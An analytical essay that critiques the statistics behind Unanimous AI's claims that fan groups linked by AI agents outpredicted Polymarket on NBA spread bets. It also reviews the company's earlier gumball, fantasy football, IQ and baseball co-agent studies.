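The paper's best results come from a subset of the games. Rosenberg and colleagues split the forecasts by conversation rate, the number of characters the average participant typed per minute. They set the cutoff at the 25th percentile, 43.0 characters per minute, reasoning that bad picks might come from discussions in which the group had less to say.

| Conversation rate | Games | Right–wrong | Accuracy | Return | One-sided p-value against 50% |
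|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 12 | 5–7 | 41.7% | −20.5% | 0.806 |
| The rest | 38 | 26–12 | 68.4% | +30.6% | 0.017 |

Rosenberg and colleagues report only one p-value below 0.05 for accuracy, the 0.017, and they include it in their abstract. They also used the 38 games, rather than all 50, for their significance test against Polymarket.

How much the p-value of 0.017 means depends on when the researchers chose the cutoff. A rule to drop the quietest quarter would cause no problem if they fixed it before the games. If researchers look at the results first, they can try several rules and keep the one that works best, and the p-value then understates the chance of a false positive. This problem is well known in medical research, where studies divide patients into "high" and "low" groups on a blood test or tumour measurement. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal'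 cutpoints*, examined the practice of trying every possible cutoff and reporting the one with the smallest p-value, which produces false positives about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Nothing in the paper shows that the authors searched in this way. The 25th percentile is a conventional place to split data, and a search for the smallest p-value might well have produced a less conventional one. But they don't say when they chose this cutoff or whether they tried others. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer researchers, recommends that authors state how they chose each cutoff for this reason.

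The choice of what to measure matters as much as the choice of cutoff. The researchers could have filtered the games by conversation rate, number of messages, strength of the final score, size of the spread or how evenly people took part. If they had considered five such filters, all unrelated to one another and to accuracy, there would be a nearly 40% chance that at least one would separate right from wrong picks as well as conversation rate did.

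The two p-values also don't establish that accuracy differed between the busier and quieter discussions. Accuracy was significantly different from 50% in the busier set but not in the quieter one, and testing for a difference between the sets requires comparing them directly. Makin and Orban de Xivry include this error in their list of ten common statistical mistakes. With only 12 games in one set, almost any result there would fail to reach significance.

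One way to test whether the quiet discussions were less accurate is to draw 12 picks at random from all 50, of which 31 were right and 19 wrong. On average, 7.4 of the 12 will be right. Five or fewer will be right about 9% of the time, so the quiet discussions' 5–7 record has a one-sided p-value of 0.09, or a two-sided p-value of 0.17. The authors call the accuracy of the quiet discussions "significantly lower", but this test doesn't support that. The quiet discussions got only two or three fewer games right than expected. If two of their seven wrong picks had been right, their record would have been 7–5, or 58%, close to the 62% for all 50 picks.

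Even this test may overstate the evidence, because it treats the 12 quiet forecasts as independent. Each group forecast four games, and some groups are probably more talkative than others, so the 12 forecasts could have come from as few as three groups. In that case, the result may reflect those particular groups more than quiet conversations in general.

Even in the slowest discussion, the average person typed only four or five words fewer over five minutes than someone at the cutoff. The authors say that conversation rate and accuracy were positively correlated, but they report accuracy only for the two sets and give no correlation coefficient. If more discussion leads to better picks, accuracy should also rise within the other 38 games, from the moderately busy discussions to the busiest, but they don't say whether it did.

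Rosenberg and colleagues nevertheless take the pattern to suggest that accuracy came from the depth of the debate and not merely from adding up opinions. There are other possible explanations. Knowledgeable fans may type more and pick better, and some games may give people more to talk about, such as a recent injury with an obvious effect on the result. People may also tire towards the end of a session, writing less and thinking less carefully. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to vary the amount of discussion themselves, for example by giving some groups two minutes and others five.

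The authors also found that the groups' 68.4% accuracy was higher than that of 95% of individuals. They don't say whether they removed the same 12 games from the individuals' records. If they didn't, they compared the groups' better games with all of the individuals' forecasts.

The conversation rule could still be useful. A bettor could follow it because the software has the rate as soon as a discussion ends, before the game starts. Applying the rule to a new set of games, with the cutoff fixed at 43 characters, would be a fair test.

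The authors filter the games by typing speed, although the choice between risking 10 and 20 points was a more obvious way to separate good picks from bad ones. If the method works as they describe, the high-confidence picks should have been right more often, but they give no accuracy figures by confidence. Schumann and colleagues did report accuracy by confidence in their 2025 baseball study, so habit doesn't easily explain the omission. The scores for all 50 games already exist, so the authors could publish the breakdown without running another session.

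## Did the groups really beat Polymarket?

Polymarket's 54.8% is harder to interpret than the groups' 62% because it depends on the rule the authors used to turn trading into one answer per game. Traders buy and sell shares at changing prices, often for days, and nobody makes a single pick for the whole exchange.

Rosenberg and colleagues used Polymarket's API, which lets programs download its data, to look up the same 50 games at the same spreads. They counted Polymarket as correct on a game if "more contracts were placed on the team that beat the spread" (a contract is a share). They don't list the games or give the prices or the number of contracts on each team.

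### How the authors scored Polymarket

Polymarket's 54.8% score doesn't match any whole number of games out of 50, since 27 right would be 54% and 28 would be 56%. It doesn't fit the 38 busier games either, because the closest result, 21 right, would be 55.3%. Among totals of up to 56 games, only 17 out of 31 and 23 out of 42 round to 54.8%.

Polymarket may have had no market at the DraftKings spread for some games, and the authors may have left those games out. But they also calculate a profit from buying Polymarket shares in all 50 games, which they could do only with a price for each. The 54.8% may instead be a figure such as the average share of contracts on the team that beat the spread, or it may be a mistake. The answer matters because if Polymarket's record covers only 31 or 42 games, the groups' record on those games could be well above or below 62%.

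The phrase "more contracts" is also unclear. Polymarket issues shares in pairs, one for each team, so neither team can have more outstanding shares than the other.

The researchers must have counted something else, most likely the number of each team's shares traded. That number is a poor guide to what traders believed, because every trade has both a buyer and a seller. If one trader buys 100 Minnesota shares from another, Minnesota's count rises by 100, even though the seller has become less keen on Minnesota. A trader who loses confidence in Minnesota can also buy Portland shares instead of selling Minnesota ones. This has much the same effect on the trader's position but adds to Portland's count. Polymarket's software treats these two trades as equivalent, and automatically shows an offer to buy one team's shares at 40 cents as an offer to sell the other's at 60, as Cheng, Yang and Zou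 (2026) explain in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

Polymarket's public trading record has an entry for each waiting offer that a trade fills and one more that summarises the whole trade, so adding up all the entries counts every trade twice. Yang (2026) describes this problem in *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets*, the master's thesis behind the UCLA study. Rosenberg and colleagues don't say which entries they used.

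The choice of measure can change which team appears to be the favourite. Suppose 40 people each buy 25 Portland shares, and one person buys 2,000 Minnesota shares. Minnesota leads by 2,000 shares to 1,000, but Portland leads by 40 buyers to one. The price might end the day at 50 cents, favouring neither team.

The paper also gives no cutoff time for the Polymarket trades it counts. Trading continues during games, so if the count includes fourth-quarter trades, many of them came from people who could see the score, which would make Polymarket look more accurate. If the count stopped the day before the game, Polymarket would have missed late injury news that the groups had. The only hint is a May blog post in which Unanimous AI mentioned 48 hours of trading without saying when they ended. Each group made its forecast at a known time on game day, so the natural comparison is with Polymarket's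 price at that moment.

These details matter more because the researchers added at least part of the Polymarket comparison after they knew how the groups had done, when they could also look up who had beaten the spread in every game. Nothing suggests that they tried several scoring rules and kept the most favourable one. But a reader can't tell how Polymarket would have scored under a different rule, and a change of three or four games would erase the groups' lead.

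### A gap of three or four games

The paper's test of accuracy against Polymarket has a p-value of 0.062. It compares Polymarket's 54.8% with the groups' 68.4% on the 38 games that remained after the researchers removed the quietest discussions, not with the groups' 62%. A one-sided test of 26 right out of 38 against a fixed rate of 54.8% also gives 0.062, so this is almost certainly the calculation the researchers made.

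The comparison is lopsided because the study dropped the 12 games with quiet discussions, on which the groups had 5 right and 7 wrong, from the groups' record but not from Polymarket's. The study describes the two figures as covering the same set of games, yet it never reports how Polymarket did on the remaining 38. If those games were easier to call, Polymarket may have done better on them too.

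The same test gives a much weaker result on the headline figures. A forecaster whose true accuracy is 54.8% would get 31 or more out of 50 right about 19% of the time.

Even 0.19 is a little generous, because it treats 54.8% as Polymarket's true long-run accuracy. That rate comes from the same small set of games, so luck affected it too. A better test would compare the groups with Polymarket only on the games where they backed different teams, because whenever they backed the same team, they were both right or both wrong.

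If Polymarket got 27 of the 50 games right, the groups led by four, so they won four more of their disagreements with Polymarket than they lost. If there were 20 disagreements, the groups won 12 and lost 8, and random guessing would do at least that well a quarter of the time. The best case for the groups is that they disagreed with Polymarket on only four games and won all four, which has a one in 16 probability by chance, a p-value of 0.0625. If Polymarket got 28 right, the lead is three games and the lowest possible p-value is 0.125. As long as both records cover the same 50 games, the headline gap cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however many disagreements there were.

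Unanimous AI nevertheless wrote in *We've Been Busy* (2026), a blog post of 16 June, that its teams had outperformed Polymarket "by a statistically significant margin", and gave the figures of 62% and 55% in the next sentence. The paper contains no test of those two figures. It says that the 68.4% "substantially outperformed" Polymarket, but doesn't call the difference significant. The p-value of 0.062 would pass the looser 10% standard that the paper applies elsewhere, but it is for the 68.4%, not the 62%.

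Fifty games were never likely to settle the matter. If the true rates really were 62% and 54.8%, a study of this size would have had less than a one-in-four chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance. With Polymarket's rate treated as fixed, the number of games required is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.548 × 0.452) + 0.842 × √(0.62 × 0.38)) ÷ 0.072]² ≈ 290.

Here 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold, 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of success, and 0.072 is the gap between the two rates. The gap is squared in the denominator, so halving it would roughly quadruple the number of games. If the calculation also allows for luck in Polymarket's record, and the two sets of picks are unrelated, the number rises to about 580. It would be lower if the groups and Polymarket often agreed, because the difference between their records would vary less by chance.

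An NBA regular season has 1,230 games, more than enough to provide 290 scored games. At four games a session, that would take at least 73 sessions, compared with 14 in the study.

### A price of 51 cents is not a pick

The main problem with the comparison is that Polymarket's prices gave both teams nearly even odds, and a larger sample would not fix that. Rosenberg and colleagues report that 100 shares in the groups' chosen team cost roughly $49 to $51 per game, which put each team's chance of beating the spread at roughly 49% to 51%.

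The researchers converted each of these near-even markets into a definite pick and marked it right or wrong, but they left the groups' toss-ups out of the record.

The toss-up band, from −0.08 to +0.08, covers the middle 4% of the groups' scale. On Polymarket's scale of 0 to 100 cents, the middle 4% runs from 48 to 52 cents. The equivalence is rough because the two scales measure different things, but by this standard probably all 50 games were toss-ups on Polymarket, leaving it with no record to compare with the groups'.

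Scoring such prices as picks mostly measures luck. Suppose the prices were exactly right and the higher-priced team always cost 51 cents. Picking that team in every game would be correct 51% of the time in the long run, but over 50 games the score would typically land about seven percentage points above or below that. The same prices could easily have given Polymarket a score of 44% or 58%. The seven-point gap between Polymarket and the groups is no larger than this random variation.

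"Beating Polymarket" therefore means almost the same here as beating the bookmakers, because both forecast each game as about even. The fair benchmark for the groups is close to 50%. The evidence that they did better than that is the p-value of 0.059 for their 31 correct picks, and Polymarket's 54.8% adds very little to it.

The Brier score is a standard way to compare probability forecasts without turning them into picks. It is the squared difference between the probability given to an outcome and what happened, which counts as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Servan-Schreiber (2026) defines it this way in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, a report on a play-money prediction market. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Some reports, including parts of Servan-Schreiber's, add the squared errors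 for both outcomes, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question.

Suppose Minnesota shares cost 51 cents. If Minnesota beats the spread, the market's score is (1 − 0.51)² = 0.2401. If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.51)² = 0.2601. The scores are nearly the same, as they should be for a forecast that barely leaned either way. The study's method, however, treats the first result as a full success and the second as a full failure.

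The difference is just as clear over a whole season. The table shows Brier scores over 50 games for a market that gives one team a 51% chance in every game, and for the groups' actual record with two invented levels of confidence.

| Forecast in every game | Right | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market: 51% for one team | 27 of 50 | 54% | 0.249 |
| Market: 51% for one team | 22 of 50 | 44% | 0.251 |
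| Groups: 60% for their pick | 31 of 50 | 62% | 0.236 |
| Groups: 80% for their pick | 31 of 50 | 62% | 0.268 |

Bad luck that cuts the market's accuracy by ten percentage points changes its Brier score by only 0.002. Whether the groups beat the market on this score depends on how much confidence they expressed. They would have beaten it if they had put 60% on each pick. At 80%, they would have done worse than someone who answered 50% every time, because the Brier score penalizes overconfidence.

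Nobody can calculate the groups' real Brier score without a way to convert their forecasts into probabilities. The researchers could develop a conversion using past games and apply it unchanged to new ones. They would also need Polymarket's price at the time of each session. They could then include every game, even the toss-ups, and the comparison would no longer depend on which team had more contracts. A good score on these 50 games would still depend on the same 31 correct picks, so luck could have affected it just as much.

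### Betting the groups' picks on Polymarket

One comparison in the paper avoids most of these problems. Rosenberg and colleagues imagined buying 100 Polymarket shares in the groups' chosen team for each game. The 50 purchases would have cost about $2,500, and the 31 correct picks would have paid $100 each, or $3,100 in total. The authors put the profit at $634.

This is the best argument that the groups knew something Polymarket's traders did not. It uses the market's actual prices, without having to turn them into picks. If those prices had already reflected everything the fans knew, buying shares on the fans' advice would have made no money on average. A bettor also needs to know only what a share cost, not how many contracts were on each team.

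The profit is larger than the $600 that 31 wins would earn if every share cost 50 cents. It implies an average share price of about 49.3 cents, so the groups had a very slight tendency to pick the team that Polymarket's traders thought less likely to win. The return is about 26%, compared with 18.4% for the same picks after a bookmaker's charge.

The study compared the groups' $634 profit with the results of simulated bettors who chose a random team in each game and paid Polymarket's prices. The groups earned more than 96% of these bettors did (p = 0.039). This is the only result in the paper that uses all 50 scored games and is significant at the 0.05 level.

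The p-value for the groups' profit is less impressive next to the 0.059 from the count of correct picks. At prices close to 50 cents, profit depends almost entirely on the number of wins. A random bettor needs at least 32 wins to be sure of making more than $634, and 3.2% of random bettors will get that many. Another 2.7% will get exactly 31, the same as the groups, and earn about $600, varying slightly with the prices they paid. The p-value must therefore fall between 0.032 and 0.059. It came out below 0.05 because most random bettors with 31 wins paid slightly more for their shares than the groups did, and so made slightly less money.

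The profit test and the test against the bookmakers depend on the same 31 correct picks, so they are two versions of one result. One more wrong pick would have cut the profit by $100. The simulated bettors chose at random, so comparing the groups with them doesn't show how the groups did against the people who traded on Polymarket. The authors didn't examine whether those people made money from the 50 games.

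Trading costs would have reduced the profit only slightly. Polymarket charged no fees on NBA markets at the time, according to Yang. Dune, a blockchain data company, says Polymarket first charged traders fees on 7 January 2026, and only on short-term cryptocurrency contracts and a few sports competitions, including college basketball.

The other cost is the difference between the best offers to buy and to sell. Cheng and colleagues found a median pregame difference of 3.92%, or about two cents on a 50-cent share, across moneyline, spread and total-points markets. The NBA study doesn't state which price its calculation used. If it was the midpoint, a real buyer would have paid about one cent more per share, or roughly $50 over the 50 games.

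Polymarket now also charges fees on NBA games. Its sports fee per share is 0.05 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share price in dollars. At 50 cents a share, a trader buying 100 shares per game would pay $1.25 per game, or $62.50 over 50 games. Traders pay the fee only when they accept an existing offer. They can avoid it by posting their own offer, but it may never be filled.

After both costs, the profit would have been about $520, a return of about 20%. Together, they are only slightly more than the cost of one extra wrong pick. For future bets, a buyer who pays 51 cents plus the fee needs to be right about 52.3% of the time to break even, almost the same as the 52.4% needed at a bookmaker.

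Larger bets would be harder to make. One hundred shares cost about $50, well below the average trade of about $146 in the spread markets that Cheng and colleagues studied. Those markets averaged only about $53,000 in trading each, so a $10,000 bet on each game would have equaled nearly a fifth of the usual trading and would probably have pushed the price up while the bettor was buying.

### How many traders were there?

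The comparison is appealing largely because it sets 25 to 30 fans in a chat against thousands of traders with money at stake. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many people traded on each game. They estimate 4,000 to 5,000 by dividing the typical amount traded on an NBA game, which they put at $400,000 to $500,000, by an average contract size of $95.

This calculation gives the number of trades, which would equal the number of people only if everyone traded exactly once. Many people trade repeatedly on an exchange where they can buy and sell until the game ends.

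The inputs are doubtful too. The study cites Cross (2026), whose article *Kalshi Posts Record $2.9B Week on NCAA Basketball Tournaments as Polymarket Dips* covers one week in March. There, $95 is the average trade across Polymarket's whole global exchange, including markets on presidential elections, interest rates and cryptocurrency. The only amounts for single basketball games near $400,000 to $500,000 come from Polymarket US, a separate exchange with about $5.9 million in weekly trading, compared with $2.34 billion on the global one. Those games were also the busiest on Polymarket US, where the week's top ten markets ranged from $341,100 to $590,200. The study therefore seems to have divided the trading on popular games at one exchange by the average trade at another.

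The UCLA researchers counted trades on the global exchange directly, for NBA games between 4 February and 4 March 2026.

| Type of market | Number of markets | Average trades per market | Average amount traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moneyline | 176 | 10,412 | $1,427,318 |
| Spread | 769 | 367 | $53,391 |

The moneyline markets had far more than 5,000 trades each, but the study was about the spread, and the average spread market had 367 trades. Applying the study's method to the average amount traded in a spread market gives about 560 users instead of 4,000 to 5,000.

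The average of 367 trades per market probably understates trading in the market that matches a bookmaker's spread. Cheng and colleagues found between four and five spread markets per game, each with a different number of points, and traders are likely to prefer the one closest to the bookmakers' figure. Together, the spread markets on a game had about 1,600 trades, so one that matched the DraftKings spread could have had several hundred, and perhaps more than a thousand.

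The number of people forecasting each game was probably lower than the number of trades. The UCLA totals don't separate trades made before a game from those made during it, when people are reacting to the score. Some of the traders are automated programs that post offers on both teams and adjust them within seconds, without predicting who will beat the spread. The study's games also mostly came before February, while trading on NBA games was growing quickly. Cheng and colleagues put the total at $51 million in 2024, when the markets opened in October, and $890 million in 2025.

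Polymarket's prices could still be accurate, because a few traders who watch the bookmakers' odds can keep a thinly traded market close to them. Prices of 49 to 51 cents are about what the odds implied. But the company advertised the result as a small group defeating a huge crowd, and Polymarket's crowd for a typical game probably numbered in the hundreds at most. Its price may have depended more on the bookmakers' odds than on the number of traders.

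Unanimous AI has described the crowd as smaller over time. The company wrote of thousands of forecasters in its May blog post, then of "hundreds (or thousands) of human traders" for each game in its 10 June press release. Two days later, when it cited the study to support its World Cup forecast, Unanimous AI (2026) wrote of "many hundreds of traders", the closest of the three to the UCLA data.

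## Did the AI agents cause the accuracy?

Rosenberg and colleagues credit the AI agents with the groups' accuracy. In their conclusion, they give a "central role" to the Deliberative Matching Engine, the program that chooses which arguments each subgroup receives. But a group in the NBA study had several advantages over a fan picking alone, most of which don't depend on agents carrying arguments. The group pooled 25 to 30 opinions, so individual mistakes could cancel out. Its members talked about the game in rooms of four or five. The agents carried arguments from room to room, and the software gave extra weight to people who sounded sure.

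If the groups have some skill at beating the spread, any of these could be the source. Researchers can measure the effect of each by adding them one at a time and seeing how much accuracy rises.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Single fans and a majority vote of the same fans before they talk | Pooling opinions |
| That vote and an equal count of votes after fans talk in rooms without agents | Talking in a small room |
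| Rooms without agents and rooms whose agents relay arguments at random | Carrying arguments between rooms |
| Random relaying and the matching engine's choices | Picking the arguments that challenge a room most |
| An equal count of the final positions and the weighted score | Weighting conviction |

The NBA study skips all of these steps. It compares single fans, who averaged 52%, with the complete system at 62%.

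### What a simple vote might have achieved

Pooling alone could account for much of that gap. If 27 people each have a 52% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 58% of the time. Over 50 games that is 29 correct picks, two fewer than the groups got.

Real fans don't make independent mistakes, because they watch the same games, read the same injury reports and tend to like the same popular teams. A vote would therefore probably improve accuracy by less than this, and if the fans all made the same pick every time, it wouldn't improve accuracy at all. The researchers could measure how much the fans agreed by using the personal picks made before each discussion. With 25 to 30 people forecasting 56 games, the company should have between 1,400 and 1,680 of these picks. Counting them by game would show how often the majority was right,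 without another session.

The authors report the personal picks only as individual accuracy, mainly for the 43 people who took part most often. In three earlier studies, Rosenberg and his colleagues published a comparison of individuals' pooled answers with the result from Thinkscape. Counting each person's final position equally would also be easy, since the software has already estimated which answer each person supported.

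### Groups without agents

Testing the surrogate agents' effect on accuracy would have required two separate groups forecasting the same game, one with agents and one without. Researchers couldn't have switched the agents off in half of one group's rooms, because the other rooms would then have received fewer arguments too. At about $6.50 a person, a second group for each of the 14 sessions would have added roughly $2,300 to $2,700 in participant payments.

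Both groups would also need the same live graph of support. A fan who sees on the graph that most people favour Minnesota learns something about the other rooms, even without a message from an agent.

The comparison with random relaying matters because an agent may change a discussion just by posting. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports that groups with an AI facilitator shared an average of 2.9 more facts than groups without one. Agents that relayed arguments at random would post as often as the real ones, so any difference in accuracy between the two would come from the matching engine's choices.

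The study's own evidence about causes is the link between conversation rate and accuracy. Even if that link is real, it can't separate the agents' effect from that of ordinary conversation, because every room in every session had an agent. Busier discussions might be more accurate because people in the same room persuaded each other.

### The comparison studies of 2023 and 2024

Unlike the NBA study, Unanimous AI's early experiments measured the effect of pooling without conversation. But they used older versions of the software, so they are more useful as a history of the company's evidence than as a test of that study's system.

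| Task | Linked groups | Pooled individual answers | Typical individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating gumballs (error) | 12% | 25% | 55% |
| Fantasy football (points per week) | 86.8 | 74.2 | 77.2 |
| IQ test (questions right) | 80.5% | 64.1% | 45.7% |

In the gumball test, 241 people looked at a photograph of a jar and chose among ten possible answers for the number of gumballs, once alone in a survey and once in conversation across 47 linked rooms. They had up to four minutes each time. The jar held about 660 gumballs. The linked group's estimate was off by 82, the average of the survey answers by 163 and the average person by 361.

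The same people saw the same photograph, with the same options and time limit, so the linked group didn't just have better guessers. However, the comparison used only one jar, and one pair of errors, 82 and 163, can't show how often the linked group would do better. *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* seems to apply a p-value below 0.001 to both comparisons in its abstract, but the test in the results section is against the average individual. The paper also doesn't state whether people did the survey first. If they did, they had already studied the jar before the conversation began.

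The two estimates also come from different formulas. The survey figure is a plain average, which a few very high guesses can raise, while the linked group's figure is weighted towards answers that people argued for strongly. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the weighting.

The fantasy football study has more data. In fantasy football, contestants choose real players and score points based on how those players perform in that week's games. Over 11 weeks of the 2023–24 season, groups of 25 to 30 fans filled five positions within a budget of $32,500, first alone in a survey and then together on Thinkscape. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each group's roster with one made up of the most popular survey choice at each position.

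The two methods chose the same player in 40 of 55 cases. In the other 15, the group's player scored more 13 times, which would happen by luck about once in 270 attempts. This head-to-head count, a kind that the comparison with Polymarket lacks, is fairly strong evidence that the linked groups did better than that particular way of pooling.

Taking the most popular choice at each position was a weak way of pooling, though. A good roster needs a plan for spending the money, because someone who saves on a quarterback can afford a better receiver. This method mixes many people's plans, so the popular roster scored fewer points than the median individual. In two of the weeks it also went over budget, and the researchers had to swap a player. The groups on Thinkscape filled one position at a time and knew how much money they had left. Their advantage may have come largely from being able to plan,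 which doesn't help with an NBA pick. They were also choosing for the second time that day.

In the IQ study, groups of about 35 people answered questions from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Rosenberg and colleagues set the average score of 35 people who took the test alone at an IQ of 100. On that scale, the linked groups scored 128. This score compares the groups with those 35 paid participants, not with the general population.

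This is the only one of the three papers with a section on what the AI agents contributed. The researchers asked whether the gain came from dividing people into small rooms and combining their answers, or from passing insights between rooms. They simulated a vote by drawing people at random from those who had taken the test alone and sorting them into six rooms. They took the most popular answer in each room, then the most popular answer across the rooms. Over 10,000 repetitions, the simulated groups averaged 64.1%, equivalent to an IQ of 115.

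More than half of the linked groups' gain over the average individual therefore came from voting alone. The authors suggest that the remaining 13 IQ points reflect the benefits of their method. But the people in the imaginary rooms had never spoken to one another, so those points could come from talking within a room, from the agents, from weighting conviction, or from some mixture of these.

Discussion is an especially likely explanation for accuracy on a test like this, because once one person spots the rule behind a pattern, they can explain it and the others can check it. In a room of five, that could turn one correct answer into five with no help from an agent. Sports fans predicting which team will beat the spread can't check an answer this way before the game.

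The IQ paper includes a chart for one question that shows when each room first considered the correct answer and marks the messages in which agents introduced it to rooms where nobody had yet argued for it. The company could make similar charts for the NBA games and count how often a room changed its pick after an agent relayed an argument, and how often the change was for the better. These counts would still not show what the rooms would have done without the agents.

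Unanimous AI has also compared Thinkscape with ordinary chat rooms, where people do talk, but it measured participation and satisfaction, not accuracy. In a brainstorming test that Rosenberg describes, groups of 75 used both Thinkscape and one large chat room. A majority said that Thinkscape was more productive and produced better solutions, but the test didn't establish whether the solutions were better.

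### A co-agent in half the rooms

The company's best-controlled experiment is the 2026 baseball study by Schumann and colleagues. It tested co-agents, which bring outside information into a discussion, by randomly choosing which rooms had one.

The researchers ran five sessions over three weeks in August, each with 24 to 32 baseball fans in rooms of four or five. The fans forecast 34 Major League Baseball games. For half the forecasts, they discussed which team would win and by how much. For the rest, they discussed whether the two teams' combined runs would be over or under a number bookmakers had published. Each discussion lasted four and a half minutes.

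For every question, half of the rooms had a co-agent named Scout and half had only people. The researchers switched the two halves after each question. They also reshuffled the fans into new rooms after sets of questions in which each room had Scout half the time. As a result, knowledgeable fans and easy games should have been spread about equally between the two conditions.

Scout followed the conversation and estimated how urgently participants needed information, for example because someone had voiced a doubt or made a claim that seemed wrong. It then searched the open internet and posted a short message with its source. It held back less urgent facts until some time had passed since its last message. It posted two or three messages per discussion, which made up 18% of the messages in its rooms. People wrote as much with Scout present as without it.

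| Question | Rooms | Right–wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy expected from betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | With Scout | 42–13 | 76.4% | 56.2% |
| Winner | People only | 33–22 | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| Over/under | With Scout | 21–30 | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| Over/under | People only | 22–27 | 44.9% | 52.8% |

Expected accuracy is the average chance of the rooms' picks being right, according to the odds. For winners it was almost the same in both conditions, so Scout didn't improve accuracy just by steering rooms towards heavy favourites. The rooms with Scout got about 11 more picks right than the odds implied. That advantage is surprisingly large for an agent that reads public web pages, because bookmakers and bettors can read the same pages before the game.

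The authors also measured how far each forecast was from the result. They used the NBA study's scale of −2 to +2, with each end here meaning a win by three or more runs. On winner questions, forecasts from rooms with Scout were 0.218 points closer to the result on average (p = 0.006), which the authors describe as a 25% reduction in error.

The 25% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A drop of 0.218 is a 25% reduction only if the rooms without Scout had an average error of about 0.87. These rooms picked the wrong team 40% of the time, and on this scale every wrong pick has an error of more than 1. Suppose a room always forecasts a win by one or two runs, picks the right team 60% of the time, and half of the games end with a margin of three or more. Its average error would be 1.3, and a drop of 0.218 would be a 17% reduction. The p-value doesn't depend on the percentage,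 so this discrepancy doesn't weaken the evidence for some improvement.

The paper gives one example of Scout in action. People in one room were discussing a game between the San Francisco Giants and the Boston Red Sox, and doubted the Giants because of their pitching. Scout pointed out that the Giants' starting pitcher had done well recently. They moved towards the Giants but still favoured Boston by one or two runs, and Boston won by two. Scout's message supported the losing team, but it seems to have made the forecast of the margin more accurate without changing the pick.

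### Many rooms, few games

The 110 winner picks came from only about 17 games, because three or four rooms of each kind forecast each game. Picks on the same game aren't independent, since one result decides which of them were right. If three rooms pick Boston and Boston wins, the record gains three correct picks from a single game.

The p-value of 0.050 for raw accuracy matches the result of a one-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two success rates. The test calculates how often the set representing Scout's rooms would get at least 42 of the right picks if the 75 right and 35 wrong picks were divided at random into two sets of 55. It treats every pick as a separate trial, so it ignores any connection between picks. A two-sided version gives about 0.10.

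Some of the dependence cancels out because both kinds of room forecast the same games, so an upset hurts both. That alone would make the test somewhat too cautious. But the rooms with Scout also shared a source of information that the others lacked. If Scout found the same article about a pitcher in three rooms and persuaded all three to pick the right team, the experiment would gain three correct picks from one piece of information. Scout's searches could help or mislead the rooms on only about 17 games, even though there were 55 picks.

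The problem is more serious in the comparison with the betting odds, where nothing offsets it. The authors report that rooms with Scout beat the odds with a p-value of 0.002, from a calculation that treats the rooms' 55 picks as independent. If all the rooms with Scout had agreed on every game, the same accuracy would amount to about 13 correct picks out of 17, and the p-value would be about 0.07. The rooms probably disagreed on some games, so a fair p-value should lie between 0.002 and 0.07.

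The test of forecast error is better. The authors used a mixed-effects model, which allows for some games being harder to predict and some rooms being better informed. However, the model assumes that Scout's effect is the same in every game. If Scout helped a lot in some games and hurt accuracy in others, the p-value of 0.006 makes it look more certain than it is that Scout would help in the next 17 games. The result is still the strongest evidence in the company's research that any AI agent improved a forecast.

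### Winners and totals

On the over/under questions, accuracy was slightly lower with Scout, and the average error was slightly higher, by 0.110 points (p = 0.481). With both types of question combined, the rooms with Scout were right 59.4% of the time and the others 52.9%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in three.

Schumann and colleagues suggest that co-agents help only when people already know something about the task, and that the fans were largely guessing about total runs. That could be true, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the pattern. Their interaction test, which directly compares Scout's effect on the two types of question, gave a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

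Fans might do worse on totals for a simpler reason. Bookmakers choose the over/under number so that both sides have a roughly even chance, as they do with a point spread. Without Scout, fans got 22 of 49 totals right, which is about what guessing would produce.

The NBA study's task, picking against the spread, is much closer to an over/under question than to naming a winner. On the baseball questions most like this task, co-agents made no measurable difference, and the fans showed no skill with or without them.

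### Popular with participants

Unanimous AI (2026) launched co-agents as a product on 27 August, the same month as the baseball sessions. Schumann and colleagues had not yet finished their paper, which cites a web page they consulted on 6 September. The company offered three types of co-agent: one to search an organisation's own data, one to search the internet and one to contribute ideas to brainstorming. The baseball experiment tested only the type that searches the internet.

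The company wrote that its published research showed better outcomes for teams with co-agents. It first cited a 2024 study in which, according to the release, 87% of participants thought the agents' information had strengthened their decisions. Rosenberg's *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making* gives the figure as 85% and also reports how the teams scored. Groups of 25 chose fantasy baseball players in ten sessions, and in five of these each room could question an "Infobot" loaded with statistics. Those five sessions scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results don't demonstrate a useful effect, though five sessions of each kind are too few to rule one out.

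The company's other example was a World Cup forecast by 80 people and 20 co-agents. No group made the same forecast without co-agents, so the forecast's success can't show what the co-agents added.

Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for such a comparison. After the 2026 baseball sessions, 77% of those who answered a survey thought their groups had made their smartest forecasts with Scout. They answered before the evening's games, when nobody knew which forecasts were right, and their answers covered the over/under questions as well as the winners. People can also like an AI agent that changes little. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), an experiment with 879 people dividing money among charities, found that participants preferred having an AI facilitator even though it didn't significantly increase agreement. They felt more included, but their participation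 hadn't measurably improved.

### A different kind of agent

Even a clear success for Scout would provide little evidence about the agents in the NBA study. Scout adds facts from the internet that nobody in the room may have known, whereas a surrogate agent only passes on what people in other rooms have written. The baseball experiment tests whether a group forecasts better when Scout does research for it. To test the claim that the NBA groups forecast better when they see one another's arguments, the company would have to vary the links between rooms.

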